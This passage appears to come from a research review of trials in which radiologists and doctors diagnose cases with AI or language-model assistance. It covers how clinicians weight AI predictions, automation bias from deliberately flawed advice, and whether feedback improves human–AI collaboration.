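To explain this pattern, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. They modelled a radiologist's final estimate in terms of odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

An ideal reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the version that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. That mistake alone would only have reduced the predictions' benefit, because moving too little in the right direction still brings a person closer to the truth.

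The harm came from a second mistake, which was that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 50%, and the AI's prediction is 30%. Taken separately, 30% is twice the usual rate, so it seems to count in favour of the condition. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would raise the estimate to about 56%. But a lower probability based on the same image is normally a reason to lower the estimate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, where the ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

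The researchers estimate that on 23% of cases, the radiologists' way of reading the evidence pointed in the wrong direction. The AI's predictions increased the error by 0.042 on those cases. On another 52%, where radiologists could go too far in the right direction, the predictions increased it by 0.032. On the remaining 25%, they reduced it by 0.095. Weighted by how often each type of case occurred, these effects almost cancel out.

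In the first and third groups, the researchers randomly offered some radiologists a chance of winning $120 that rose with the accuracy of their estimates. This had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.95) or time (p = 0.37). The radiologists were already about as accurate as those who had originally diagnosed the patients, so they may already have been trying about as hard as they could. They worked more slowly with the AI and gave it too little weight, so saving effort or deferring to it without thinking doesn't explain their mistakes well.

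Agarwal and colleagues therefore favour giving each case to either a radiologist or the AI. They calculated the best way to divide cases when checking for cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and varying the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. That policy would be more accurate than having radiologists read every case and would save about $4.90 per patient.

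The saving may be hard to achieve in practice. The calculation covers one condition at a time, but a hospital saves a radiologist's time only if the AI can handle everything else on the X-ray. The researchers also did not test the policy on a new group of radiologists, who might read differently if they knew that the AI had sent them the hard cases. The advice assumes that radiologists make the two reasoning mistakes. If training could correct those mistakes, the best policy would send many more cases to radiologists working with AI.

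### Doctors using language models

Trials of language models have mostly found larger gains. One exception, mentioned earlier, is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 50 doctors in which GPT-4 did not clearly improve scores. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors took 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

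In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave the same written cases to 70 US doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and comment on each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different.

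Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first took an average of 631 seconds per case, against 688 for those who gave their own answer first (p = 0.11). The difference became significant when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, but all six came from the answer-first group, so the groups being compared were no longer fully randomized. Both groups had help from the AI, so their times don't show whether it saved time.

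The trial also found that the AI may anchor on the doctor's diagnoses, which would make it less useful as a check on them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI did.

Written cases leave out the conversation with the patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and their list included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis on the list was also right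 more often with the assistant, but that gain could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

That comparison favours the AI somewhat, because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. The three researchers also chose unusually difficult cases, and two of the researchers have links to the company that makes the assistant.

The way a model presents its answer may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan.

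| What the AI gave | AI correct | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, likeliest first | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column separate cases where the AI's explanation was right from those where it was wrong.)

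Better advice may explain much of the gain that Spitzer and colleagues found when an AI gave radiologists step-by-step reasoning. This AI was right more often than the one that gave almost no explanation. On cases where the study's three AI versions were all right or all wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists who got the reasoning also followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got almost no explanation, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors find the AI's errors.

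### When the advice to doctors is wrong

Bad AI advice can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

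Doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors given recommendations without errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. All the doctors had taken the course and received AI recommendations, so we can't tell from the trial whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

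Experience gives professionals some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Radiologists would be unlikely to trust a real system for long if it were wrong on 30% of mammograms.

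Some of these doctors would have made the same mistakes without the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues could estimate how many because the assistant also ran, hidden from the doctors, during unassisted consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not. About 70% of the apparent over-reliance would therefore have happened anyway, and the rest could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

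Evidence that seems to support a wrong answer can also mislead doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors were still less accurate than the AI, even with its help.

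| Doctor's view of the sources | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| None supports it | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

Looking for support was sensible, because on questions that three doctors had rated, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 66% when they did not. But when a wrong AI answer seemed to have support, doctors who had the right answer usually gave it up. The table doesn't prove that the sources changed the doctors' minds, because the researchers did not randomly vary the sources, and a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

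### Feedback and longer use

The pooled data give some support to the sceptics' point about learning. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

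| Studies | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explained its answers, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explained its answers, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Overall, the evidence that feedback matters is weak, since the data are only 2.4 times as likely if it matters as if it does not. Among results with explanations, the data are 21 times as likely if feedback matters. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how much to trust the AI.

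None of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The ten that gave it may have used easier tasks or weaker AIs, and weaker AIs alone would make synergy more likely. The pattern had the same direction after the researchers adjusted for the other features recorded in the meta-analysis, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. Most studies report only an average over all cases, including early ones that people answered before they had time to learn, so the benefit of feedback could be larger than the estimate.

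However, feedback after every case did not make explanations helpful in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. In the dot experiments by Zonca and colleagues, people who got this feedback still gave too little weight to advice from good advisers.

Many professionals get little feedback at work. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, or never find out. An experiment without feedback may resemble that job more closely than one that reveals the answer after each case.

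The 33 radiologists who returned for four sessions provide rare evidence on repeated use. By the last session they were about 80 seconds faster per patient than in the first, but the effect of the AI's predictions on their accuracy had not changed significantly. Each had read 240 X-rays by then, half of them with the AI. Years of experience did not reliably predict which radiologists gained from the AI, although those who judged their own ability more accurately gained more.

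Apart from the MASAI trial of breast screening, randomised evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes on patients with and without the chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's text. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctor would have written anyway, and comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss a few copied mistakes.
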